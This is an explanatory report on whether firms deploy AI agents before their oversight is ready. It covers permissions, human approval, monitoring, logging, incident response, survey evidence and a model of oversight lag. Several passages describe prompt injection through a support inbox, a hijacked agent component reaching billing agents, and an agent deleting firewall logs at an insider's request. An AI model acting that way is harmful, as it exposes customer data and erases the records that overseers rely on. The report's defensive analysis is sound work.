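# Do firms deploy AI agents before building the oversight they need?

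## What oversight does an AI agent in a company need?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as running commands, querying databases or sending messages. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort IT requests and prepare payments. A firm deploys an agent when it puts it to real work with live data, live systems or real users, which excludes trials in an isolated setting. This work requires access to the firm's systems, and an agent with that access can pay the wrong person, expose a customer's data or delete records. A firm that deploys agents therefore needs an oversight process, meaning a working arrangement of people, rules and tools to limit, watch, review and stop them.

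A chatbot is easier to supervise than an agent. *CAGE-1*, which proposes a method for evaluating company agents, says that a chatbot produces text, while an agent can produce action (Sure, 2026). People can ignore or correct a bad paragraph, but once an agent has made a bank transfer, the money has already gone. Ordinary automation also acts, but *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on agents in smaller companies, describes it as running predefined steps against fairly stable interfaces (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026). An agent is given a goal and works out the steps as it goes, and it may take different steps the next time it does the same task.

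An AI agent also acts through credentials, the keys and passwords that open a firm's systems. A payment system that receives a valid key will pay, even if the agent's reasoning was poor. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A firm therefore has to settle most of its oversight before an agent acts.

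### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen appliances and uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can read the support inbox, look up orders, check the returns policy, issue refunds through the payment provider and email customers. On a Friday afternoon, a customer writes that a €140 blender arrived with a cracked jug.

The agent first reads the message and opens the order. Permissions are the technical limits on which systems, data and actions an agent can reach, and here they should let it open only the orders of the customer who wrote. Strangers can write to the inbox and include instructions aimed at the agent, a trick called prompt injection. If the developers gave the agent access to the whole customer database because that was quicker, a message asking for the last fifty orders, with names and addresses, might get them. The Australian Signals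 Directorate and its partners describe a similar case. An attacker takes over a scheduling component attached to a support agent, the agent keeps relying on authorisations it stored at start-up, and the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend, among other measures, checking permissions at every request, because a single check at start-up becomes outdated.

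Next the agent compares the order with the returns policy and prepares a refund. Human approval means that a person must consent before an agent carries out a given action. The shop has set the threshold for approval at €200, so the blender refund goes through without it. The next request is for a €1,900 espresso machine, and the agent misreads the clause on refurbished goods. A supervisor who sees the request next to the clause can refuse it. Without that step, the shop pays the refund and has to ask for the money back after telling the customer in writing to keep it. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for such a checkpoint, and the six cyber agencies add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide where the checkpoints lie.

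But a supervisor with three hundred requests a day will start approving them without checking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take, because a very low rate may signal rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean the agent is good, so the shop could add a few plainly wrong refunds to the queue and see whether the supervisor catches them.

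Monitoring means watching what agents do while they run, so that someone can notice a problem and act on it. Suppose a shop's agent pays forty refunds of €140 in an hour, all to accounts opened that week. The pattern is suspicious, but each refund looks fine on its own and is below the €200 threshold, so no supervisor sees any of them. A monitor that counts refunds can raise an alert and pause the payment tool until someone has checked. Without a monitor, the shop would learn of the fraud only when the finance department closes the month's accounts.

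Logging means keeping a record of an agent's actions from which events can later be reconstructed. The shop's log should start with the customer's first message and include the orders the agent opened, the version of the policy it used, the amount refunded, and the name of anyone who approved it. Without the log, the monitor may still catch the forty refunds, but the shop cannot work out which of the three thousand before them followed the same pattern, or whose data the agent opened along the way. The log also has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent has the access to do both and does so. The agencies recommend running agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs.

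Incident response is a prepared and tested procedure for stopping an agent, limiting harm, restoring systems and informing those affected. A research proposal called *AIR* (2026) divides it into detection, containment, recovery and eradication, where eradication means preventing the same failure from happening again. When the shop's alert goes off on Saturday night, the engineer on call would withdraw the agent's payment key, send new requests to human staff, use the log to find the suspect refunds, make sure affected customers are told, and have the rule fixed before the agent comes back. Without a procedure, she might not know whether she is allowed to switch the agent off, or she might switch it off halfway through a batch and cause some customers to be refunded twice.

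The authorities disagree on whether the refund agent should be running at all. The cyber agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a refund agent handles both money and personal data. IMDA is more willing to let strong controls make up for a risky task. One of its case studies, a payroll agent at the Hong Kong data-privacy company Terminal 3, has much stronger controls than most shops would build for refunds. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those bounds, and the agent never sees a salary or an account number.

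### Knowing which agents exist, and whose they are

All of this depends on the shop knowing it has a refund agent. If a contractor set it up and then left, nobody will review its permissions or answer its alerts. Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, makes this worse because staff connect tools or agents that the people responsible have never reviewed. A firm therefore needs an inventory of its agents and a named owner for each.

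Koch and Wellbrock's minimum set of controls for small companies includes an incident process, a kill switch, and an agent register with a business owner and a technical owner for each agent. Having two owners makes sense for the refund agent, because someone in customer service knows what a proper refund looks like and someone in IT knows how to revoke the key. The cyber agencies want firms to compare the register regularly with the agents that are running and to deny access to any agent missing from it, so that unregistered agents cannot work.

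Each agent also needs its own identity. If the refund agent logs in under a supervisor's account, the log will show that the supervisor paid out the €1,900. Koch and Wellbrock rule out shared service accounts for the same reason. IMDA notes that current authorisation systems mostly grant fixed permissions to single users, and fit poorly when one agent serves several people with different rights or starts other agents. Common standards are also unfinished. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to a concept paper that the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, and the next steps were still the topic of a conference talk in November.

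### Allowed steps, harmful sequence

Firms can largely oversee AI agents with the same kinds of permissions, logs and approvals they have used for decades. The cyber agencies say that agent security belongs inside existing security frameworks, and least privilege (giving each user the minimum access a task requires) is as sound for agents as it is for employees.

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each permitted. The refund agent's job requires it to open customer records and send email. If it opens one customer's record and emails the contents to another customer, it has leaked personal data without exceeding its permissions at either step. The central argument of *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) is that the violations firms care about are often properties of the whole series of steps, or path, and can't be found by inspecting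 any one step. In fixed software, a programmer can read the path in the code before launch, but an agent's path is determined only as it runs, and the number of possible paths is enormous.

The paper then reviews the usual controls. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a policy violation less likely but cannot block it. Access control can block an action, but most implementations don't take into account what the agent did earlier. A human approver sees one proposed action, perhaps after the violation has already happened. The paper proposes a check outside the agent that runs before each step. It takes four inputs (the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action, and the state of the organisation) and returns the probability that the action would break a policy. In the shop example, an email to the customer whose record the agent has just opened would score near zero, but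 the system would give the same email a high score and hold it if it were addressed to anyone else.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at a company in this field. Its argument about sequences still holds as a matter of logic, but how much new machinery it calls for seems less certain. The shop could close this particular leak by traditional means, with an email tool that sends only to the customer on the open ticket and a lookup tool that opens only that customer's orders. That works because refunds are a narrow task. When an agent prepares reports from a dozen sources and may write to anyone, nobody can list the bad combinations beforehand, and a check that considers the agent's earlier steps seems much harder to do without.

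### A written policy is not a working control

Suppose the shop's handbook has a policy that refunds above €200 need a supervisor's consent. The developers copy the policy into the agent's instructions, and the agent now usually complies. But its payment key may still allow refunds of any amount, and the shop has a working control only when the payment system refuses those above €200 without a recorded approval. IMDA prefers this kind of control, especially for riskier actions, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt.

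Auditors have long made a similar distinction. In a 2006 standard, the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, told them to determine whether a control "operated as designed" and whether the person performing it had the authority and qualifications to do so effectively. The second test matters for AI agents too, because an approval step provides no oversight if the approver isn't allowed to refuse anything.

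Sure also points out that logs can prove what happened without proving that a limit held. A month with no refund above €200 may only mean that nobody asked for one. The direct way to test a limit is to try to break it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering did this for an internal agent at the Singapore property company City Developments. Its testers logged in through seven user accounts across four business domains and tried to steer the agent towards data that each account should not reach. For example, they asked about a hotel's revenue from an account cleared only for property. A tester could check the refund agent in five minutes by requesting €201 without approval and seeing whether the agent pays it.

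### When the oversight arrives

Oversight lag is the time between an agent's deployment and the date its oversight process works. If the shop launches its agent on 1 March with tight permissions, adds a usable log in May and first rehearses a shutdown in September, the lag is six months, because the process doesn't work until every necessary part is in place. If the agent gains the power to change delivery addresses in October, it needs oversight for that power as well, and the lag for that power is measured from October.

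Some firms have the oversight ready before deployment. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went to the agent alone, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% required an engineer's approval, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos retired the old system in 45 days, so assessing the risks first doesn't have to cause a long delay, at least at a company whose business is building agents.

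Oversight can also grow alongside deployment, while the agents' access is still limited. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested coding agents and put a first set of technical controls in place. In October 2025, it released the agents to its own staff only, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, it began building the central logging and monitoring that wider use would need.

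In the remaining situation, the company adds oversight after a failure. The shop gives its agent full access in March, loses money on a weekend in June, and then installs a refund limit and a monitor. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only 21% of respondents reported a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte, which sells advice on avoiding such retrofitting, expects adding oversight later to be slower and more expensive than building it first.

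IMDA gathered the Dayos and GovTech cases as examples of good practice, so they show that firms can work in either of these ways, but not how many do. A survey taken at a single point in time also would not reveal whether a firm with unfinished oversight has a plan to complete it. During its first phase, GovTech would have reported that agents were at work and central logging was unfinished. The shop, which had no plan at all, could have given the same answers in May.

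## What do firms report about their agents and the oversight of them?

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and from November 2025 to February 2026 it added a longer set of questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses answered, so random error is very small, but they were only around 10% of those the Bureau approached. If firms that use AI were more or less likely to respond than others, the 18% is biased, and a larger sample would not correct that.

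The 18% figure includes all firms that use AI, whether or not they use agents. It covers a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan as well as a bank whose agents move money between accounts. Most of the use seems closer to the florist's. Of the firms using AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues also find workers using AI at some firms that have not formally adopted it, and at least some of that use is presumably unapproved.

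A firm that buys an AI tool usually also has to make complementary investments, which are spending on the training, processes and controls that a new technology needs to work well and safely. The Census supplement asked about some of these, including training, changes to workflows and new technology, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Bonney and colleagues report that firms with broader AI use and more of this operational investment tended to do better commercially, and that firms that invested more were also more likely to have cut jobs. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics reports that around 40% of medium-sized and large businesses train or retrain staff to bring in AI skills, but only 11% of businesses with ten or more employees have trained over half their workforce. None of this is evidence about controls,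 because a firm can train all its staff to use AI and still have no way to switch an agent off.

### Why other surveys find so much more AI

In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. The gap between nine in ten and 18% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

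The wording of a survey question alone can nearly double the reported rate of AI use. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and 10% said yes in the second October survey, as *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes. In November the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and from mid-December onwards between 17% and 20% said yes. Few of the additional firms can have adopted AI in those weeks. An accountancy firm that used AI only to draft emails would have answered no in October and yes in December, even though its use of AI had not changed.

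Weighting firms by employment has a similar effect. Suppose nine shops have ten employees each and an insurer has 910, and only the insurer uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. The Atlanta Fed's figure of close to 80%, which drew a lot of attention, is weighted this way, as John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the Census paper, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The Census figure weighted the same way is 32%, so weighting explains only part of the gap.

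A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note compares these two surveys with a third survey, of workers. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the note's further explanations for the differing results include how substantial the use must be before a respondent counts it, what the respondent knows, and possibly a wish to give the socially desirable answer. An executive who has just announced an AI strategy is probably more inclined to report using AI than the bookkeeper who fills in the Census form.

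Surveys of executives also tend to leave out small firms, which use AI least. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower found that 23.9% of firms with fewer than 25 employees used AI, compared with 76.4% of those with more than 500. AI use seems to rise less steeply with firm size in the United States. The Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, so a survey of only large American firms would still produce a figure well below nine in ten if it used the Census question.

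### How many firms have agents

Official statistics contain very little about agents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 British firms between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, pilots included, which is about 1% of all firms with at least five employees. That estimate depends on only 59 firms and is more than eighteen months old, a long time for this technology. In follow-up interviews, very few businesses could define how agentic AI worked, so some of the 59 may not have had agents, and other firms may have had them without knowing the term. The Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but it is still exploring how to measure agentic workflows.

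Commercial surveys report a much higher share of firms with agents. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that nearly three in four organisations were giving agents access to their data and processes. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 91% of respondents to a September survey by the consulting firm EY were piloting or deploying agents. In Deloitte's survey, 74% of respondents expected their companies to be using agents at least "moderately" by 2027.

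All three samples over-represent firms that are likely to have agents. Everyone Deloitte surveyed was directly involved in an AI programme, which excluded companies without one. EY surveyed only US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Grant Thornton and EY also count pilots together with live use, although a pilot in an isolated setting isn't deployment. Agents do seem to be common at large companies with AI programmes. They are probably much rarer across the economy as a whole, but the only official figure for the whole economy is from early 2025.

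### Who answered the questions about oversight

Nearly every figure on the oversight of agents comes from a company with something to sell to firms that oversee them poorly. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing non-human identities, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Grant Thornton, Deloitte and EY all advise companies on governance. Three of the surveys are EY's. One is from October 2025 and another is from September 2026. EY ran the third, of 1,754 business and government leaders, with the research firm Oxford Economics, and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes it. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports the results of a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by IBM, which sells AI governance software.

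The market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed the largest sample, 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the survey without naming a sponsor, though the one chief executive it quotes runs Avanade, an IT consultancy.

A sponsor's commercial interest influences which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline, even when the figures are correct. EY (2026) announced its September survey with a title saying that AI implementation "outpaces oversight". That is a claim about speed, but most of the figures describe a single point in time.

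| Part of oversight | What respondents reported | Respondents | Source and sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| Approval before launch | 47% knew of governance processes bypassed to deploy AI faster | 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies | EY, via Neely |
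| Permissions | 68% review permissions; 11% automatically block actions outside an agent's scope | The same 418 | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| Monitoring | 59% monitor largely at intervals | The same 418 | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| Logging | 24% require a log entry when an agent exceeds its scope | The same 418 | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
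| Incident response | 20% have a tested response plan for AI failures | 950 senior business leaders | Grant Thornton, its own survey |
| Several parts together | 21% have a mature governance model for agents | 3,235 IT and business leaders | Deloitte, its own survey |
| Several parts together | 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 1,754 business and government leaders | EY and Oxford Economics, via EconoTimes |

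### Finding agents and approving them

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, 41% had done so more than once. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting environments, and in the custom tools and plugins of language-model platforms. One employee can set up an agent in either in an afternoon without asking anyone.

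The 82% partly reflects how thoroughly firms search, because a firm that never looks for unknown agents will report none. It still means that at most of these firms somebody had connected an agent without the security team's knowledge. In the refund shop example, the agent that a departed contractor left behind would count as such a discovery only if the shop looked for it.

In EY's September survey, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. About 70% of the executives IBM surveyed said that internal teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track it, and two-thirds said they were responsible for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. In an earlier EY survey, from October 2025, two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy agents in some form, but only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies for it.

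The surveys give very different figures for how many firms have an AI policy. Of EY's 202 respondents, 98% reported a formal AI governance policy. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 17% of businesses that use AI had any policy or guidelines on it, and 5% had a formal written one. (The executive summary gives 17% as the share with no policy, but the detailed results, 5% formal and 12% informal, add up to 17% with one.) Company size accounts for much of the difference. The British sample includes sole traders, and among its large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, 56% had a written policy. US public companies worth over a billion dollars, like those in EY's survey, have lawyers and audit committees who will expect at least a written policy.

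A general AI policy may also not cover agents. A rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, for example, doesn't determine who may give an agent a payment key. In EY's survey, around half of the companies piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to deal with them. The AI Company Data Initiative, a Thomson Reuters Foundation project, studied companies' disclosures and found that policies and committees appear more often than "evidence of operational controls, dedicated resources, escalation pathways or monitoring mechanisms", as quoted by Fierce Network.

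Approval processes also fail when people bypass them. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of EY's respondents knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure covers AI generally, not agents specifically, and doesn't distinguish a single bypass in several years from a regular practice. But it is unusually direct evidence, because respondents were reporting something that had happened, and executives had little reason to exaggerate it. The same survey suggests that these firms were skipping a useful step. Of the organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions.

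Of Vanson Bourne's 3,600 respondents, 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also said their company needs to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively. These aims are in tension, but a small firm with a slow committee could perhaps achieve both by sorting requests by risk, as Dayos did with its IT tickets.

### Permissions and human approval

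Firms report more activity on permissions than on most other parts of oversight. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% say they review permissions and 66% say they have clear guardrails that define what an agent may do. Either could be an effective control or a formality. For example, a permission review might mean that an engineer tests each credential or that a manager reads through a spreadsheet once a quarter.

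The answers about what happens when an agent exceeds its defined scope are more revealing. According to The Paypers, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. Requiring approval also stops the agent if it has to wait for an answer, so about half of these organisations have a control that should prevent an agent from exceeding its scope without permission. If the refund shop were among the 24% that require a log entry, its agent could pay out €1,900 without permission, and the firm would only have a record of the payment.

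In Vanson Bourne's survey, 25% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Some of the others may have lost track of an agent's permissions without having noticed yet.

Estimates of how many firms let agents act without human approval range from 5% to more than half. Grant Thornton found that only 5% let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 13% have fully autonomous agents, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but have people review riskier ones, and 24% involve a person in most tasks. In EY's survey with Oxford Economics, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. More than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human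 approval.

Most of this range comes from differences in the questions. EY's 41% includes firms where a person checks an agent's material decisions afterward, since the question as reported doesn't exclude review. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which runs fixed scripts. Companies have run such scripts, for example to export payroll data, without approval for decades, and this isn't generally considered a loss of oversight. Grant Thornton's 5% excludes everything that the respondent doesn't consider high-stakes. That probably rules out a single €140 refund, although forty such refunds in an hour should probably count.

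The British official surveys are closer to the low end. Only 5% of businesses using AI, and 8% of the large ones, reported any tool that makes decisions without human involvement. In the survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 67% reported significant human input or checking of AI outputs and only 2% reported none. But the follow-up interviews found that checks were usually up to whoever had been using the AI, and only a few businesses had a specific procedure. Such checks work well enough for a blog post, which the employee can read before publishing, but they come too late when an agent has already made a payment.

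### Monitoring

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 59% of organisations monitor their agents largely at intervals. How much that matters depends on the agent. A monthly check may be enough for an agent that drafts a weekly report a manager reads anyway, but even a check on Monday morning would come too late for the refund shop's forty suspicious payments. The survey doesn't relate how often organisations check an agent to how risky the agent is, so the 59% includes both sensible and careless arrangements.

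Deloitte had a stricter idea of monitoring. Its examples of mature governance include systems that track agents in real time and flag anomalies, clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval, and audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions. The 21% figure for firms with a mature model does not show which of these the other firms lacked, since a company with excellent monitoring but patchy audit trails might reasonably have answered no.

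EY's figure of 6% is the lowest in the table, and it may make monitoring look worse than it is. EY counted only organisations that had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. If 40% of organisations had each capability, and having one made an organisation no more likely to have another, then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, would have all three. In practice, a firm that is good at one is usually good at the others, which increases the overlap, so the separate shares would have to average somewhat less than 40% to produce EY's result. A plausible estimate is that perhaps a third of organisations have each capability at that level of coverage, which is still low but well above 6%.

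### Logging

Logging gets the least attention. The Cloud Security Alliance's 24% figure covers only what firms require when an agent leaves its scope. A firm that logs every action and also requires approval for unusual ones would probably have chosen the approval answer, so the share of firms with usable logs is almost certainly higher than 24%.

Grant Thornton asked leaders whether they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, and 78% lacked strong confidence that they could. This is indirect evidence about logging, because an auditor would want records of what the systems did and who was accountable. But the answers also depend on firms' policies and training, and on how confident the respondents tend to be.

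Of the companies with fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting it. Grant Thornton takes this to mean that the leading companies built their governance first and could then expand. The figures fit equally well if companies added records and controls as their use of AI grew. They also measure only confidence, and nobody audited these companies to check whether the 74% were right.

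The published results don't show how many firms could reconstruct the steps that led an agent to take a harmful action, so firms' logging might be better or worse than their incident response. Surveyors could ask respondents to reconstruct the steps behind a recent transaction and report how long it took.

### Incident response and retirement

In Grant Thornton's survey, 20% of respondents reported a tested AI incident response plan, which is the clearest figure on what firms can do after a failure. It carries some weight because it counts only tested plans, and an untried plan may rely on a phone number that no longer works. However, the respondents were not the ideal people to ask, since only 234 of the 950 worked in IT, while 390 worked in operations and 313 in finance. A finance director may not know that the security team has rehearsed a shutdown. But operations leaders who have never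 heard of a plan are unlikely to play their part in it when an agent starts sending wrong orders to suppliers.

Grant Thornton also points to an easy remedy, which is to reuse elements of the incident response that nearly every organisation has already built for cybersecurity. An engineer who can revoke a stolen password can revoke an agent's key in much the same way, as long as she knows which key belongs to which agent.

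Surveys suggest that firms need such plans fairly often, although estimates vary. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one incident involving agents in the past year. EY found that 36% had already experienced an AI incident with material negative effects. IBM reported an average of 54 agent incidents per enterprise in 2025, of which 17%, or about nine, were high-severity.

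These figures can't all be measuring the same thing. A security team that counts each blocked request as an incident will reach 54 quickly, while an executive who counts only events that reach the board will remember one or none. An average can also be high because a few enterprises report hundreds. EY's "material" sounds like the strictest definition, but among the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents who reported incidents, none said the incidents had no material business impact, and 61% reported exposed data. If that is accurate, nearly twice as many organisations suffered real harm in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey as in EY's. Security professionals may know about more incidents than senior executives do.

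Oversight also includes shutting down agents that are no longer needed. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. The report uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that outlast their purpose and keep their permissions and credentials. Suppose the refund shop replaces its agent with a newer one in November but leaves the old payment key active. Nobody reads the old agent's alerts any more, and anyone who has the key can still issue refunds.

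### Where the surveys agree, and what looks weakest

The figures on complete oversight are closer together than those on its parts. EY and Oxford Economics found that 6% had full coverage, and Deloitte found that 21% had a mature model. Of the executives IBM surveyed, 11% felt fully prepared for the scale of deployment their companies expect, an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. The research firm Gartner, cited by Fierce Network, found that 24% of organisations with a central strategy for generative AI thought they had the right governance structures for agents, compared with 4% of those without one. The questions differ and all the sponsors sell advice, research or software in this area, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, no survey found a majority who regarded their oversight of agents as finished, even though executives usually have a motive to describe their own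 companies favourably.

Answers also vary with the respondent's job and the size of the company. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54% of chief operating officers worried about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers, many of whom are responsible for deploying the agents. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better approach to approval, monitoring and control, compared with 70% of larger ones. If this pattern extends to even smaller companies, surveys of big companies understate how much oversight is missing at small ones, which can't afford a team for it. But small firms tend to have fewer agents, with less access, and the British data suggest that many have none.

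It is safest to compare parts of oversight within one survey, where the same people answered every question. Of the Cloud Security Alliance's 418 respondents, 68% reported permission reviews, 66% guardrails, 59% clear documentation of what each agent is for, and 21% formal decommissioning. Grant Thornton's figure for tested incident response is about as low, at 20%, but it surveyed different people and asked a stricter question. If the Cloud Security Alliance had asked about tested permissions, the 68% would surely have been smaller.

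Allowing for that, firms seem weakest at dealing with agents that have gone wrong or are no longer needed. This might be because an agent can't do any work until someone gives it credentials, so every launch requires at least one decision about permissions, even if it's a careless one. But an agent can run without the company ever having practised shutting it down.

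## Do the surveys show that oversight comes later?

Most respondents in these surveys describe their firms' oversight of agents as unfinished, and several publishers conclude that deployment is outpacing it. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees in June 2026. Its report, *The agent evaluation gap*, concluded that "autonomy is arriving faster than the assurance", although the methodology section says that one wave of answers is not enough to infer monthly trends. Creatio, which sells business software, reports in *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption* that only 29% of organisations have fully established AI governance "even as AI adoption accelerates". Neither report gives dates for when firms deployed agents or finished building controls.

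Researchers make the same inference. In *Context Engineering*, Vishnyakova (2026) writes that enterprise surveys "confirm that agent deployment is outpacing governance". Her evidence is that about 75% of organisations plan to deploy agents within two years, that 34% use AI to transform their business deeply, and that the share with deployed agents rose and then fell during 2025. None of these figures measures governance, so even if they are accurate, they can't confirm that governance lags behind deployment.

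A single survey could still show that many firms deployed agents before completing their oversight. If a firm has agents at work today and its oversight is incomplete, it deployed them first, unless it had everything in place at launch and fell behind later, for example by giving an agent new powers. The survey would have to show that the firms had really deployed agents and that they lacked oversight those agents needed, and the published figures are weak evidence of both.

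### Firms without agents, and words without definitions

Creatio's 29% for fully established governance is a share of all respondents, including the 30% who were still experimenting with AI, were still evaluating it, or had no plans for it. A firm that is evaluating AI and hasn't finished its rules has not deployed before building oversight, and it may be waiting for the rules. If every firm with fully established governance was among the 70% past experimentation, the share within that group was 41%. Deloitte's 21% for mature governance also includes many respondents whose companies were still planning their agents.

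Asking whether a firm has a "mature" governance model also doesn't establish whether its agents had controls when they were deployed. Suppose the refund shop has a well-controlled refund agent but no inventory of agents and no policy for future ones. Its director could truthfully answer no, even though the shop's only agent had controls from the first day. Another director, with a committee and a long handbook, might answer yes without ever having tested a limit on an agent.

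Even "monitoring" can mean something unrelated to safety. KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, surveys American executives every quarter. Its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations have monitoring dashboards. The slides for the same survey, *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), specify that these dashboards monitor AI costs. Such a dashboard would show only the few cents of computing behind the refund shop's forty suspicious payments.

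Respondents may not agree on what an agent is either. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, but the Alliance commented that the answers showed confusion about the definition. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is clearer about what it counts. It defines a production system as one that its intended users rely on in live operation, and a pilot as one released to a controlled group for evaluation, phased rollout or safety testing. The researchers kept the 86 of 306 responses that explicitly reported a system at one of these stages, and they call systems at either stage "deployed".

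Sponsors then choose the headline. Okta sells identity infrastructure, and its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, describes a "governance crisis" in which identity infrastructure is "both the problem and the solution". Strata, another identity company, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a growing gap between adoption and readiness, a claim that requires measurements from at least two points in time.

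VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to answer, and this self-selection adds a bias that is hard to measure. Someone whose agent has just failed in front of a customer may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about agent reliability than someone whose agent works.

### How long a lag would produce 21%?

If 21% is the true share of agent-deploying firms with completed oversight, a simple model can convert it into a lag between deployment and completed oversight.

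Suppose 100 firms have agents in January, 200 in July and 400 the following January, and every firm completes its oversight exactly 12 months after deploying. In the second January, only the first 100 firms have finished, which is 25% of the 400. The other 75% are on course to finish but look unprepared because they deployed less than a year ago.

In general, if deployments double every D months, the number of firms with agents at time t is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D). If every firm takes L months to complete its oversight, the firms that have finished are those that had deployed by t − L. Dividing N(t − L) by N(t) gives

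share with completed oversight = 2^(−L/D).

With D = 6 and L = 12, this is 2^(−2), or 25%. For a share of 21%, L/D must equal log₂(1/0.21), or about 2.25. The lag is then about 13.5 months if deployments double every six months and 27 months if they double every year.

The model assumes steady exponential growth, the same lag at every firm, and a survey that samples deploying firms at random and measures completion correctly. It also assumes that every firm deploys first and finishes its oversight later. The model can therefore be used to estimate how long the lag would be if every firm deployed first, but not to test whether they do.

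Other patterns would also produce the 21%. If 21% of firms have complete oversight at launch and the other 79% never finish, every survey will find 21%, and there is no typical lag to estimate. If 84% finish a year after launch and 16% never do, then with a six-month doubling time only 25% of firms will have launched at least a year ago, and the share with complete oversight is 0.84 × 25%, again 21%. Most of the firms that now lack complete oversight would eventually have it in the second case, but none would in the first.

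The implied lag also depends on how many of the respondents' firms had agents. If only half did, and these included all the firms with mature oversight, then 42% of deployers would have mature oversight. The lag would then fall by one doubling time, from 13.5 months to 7.5.

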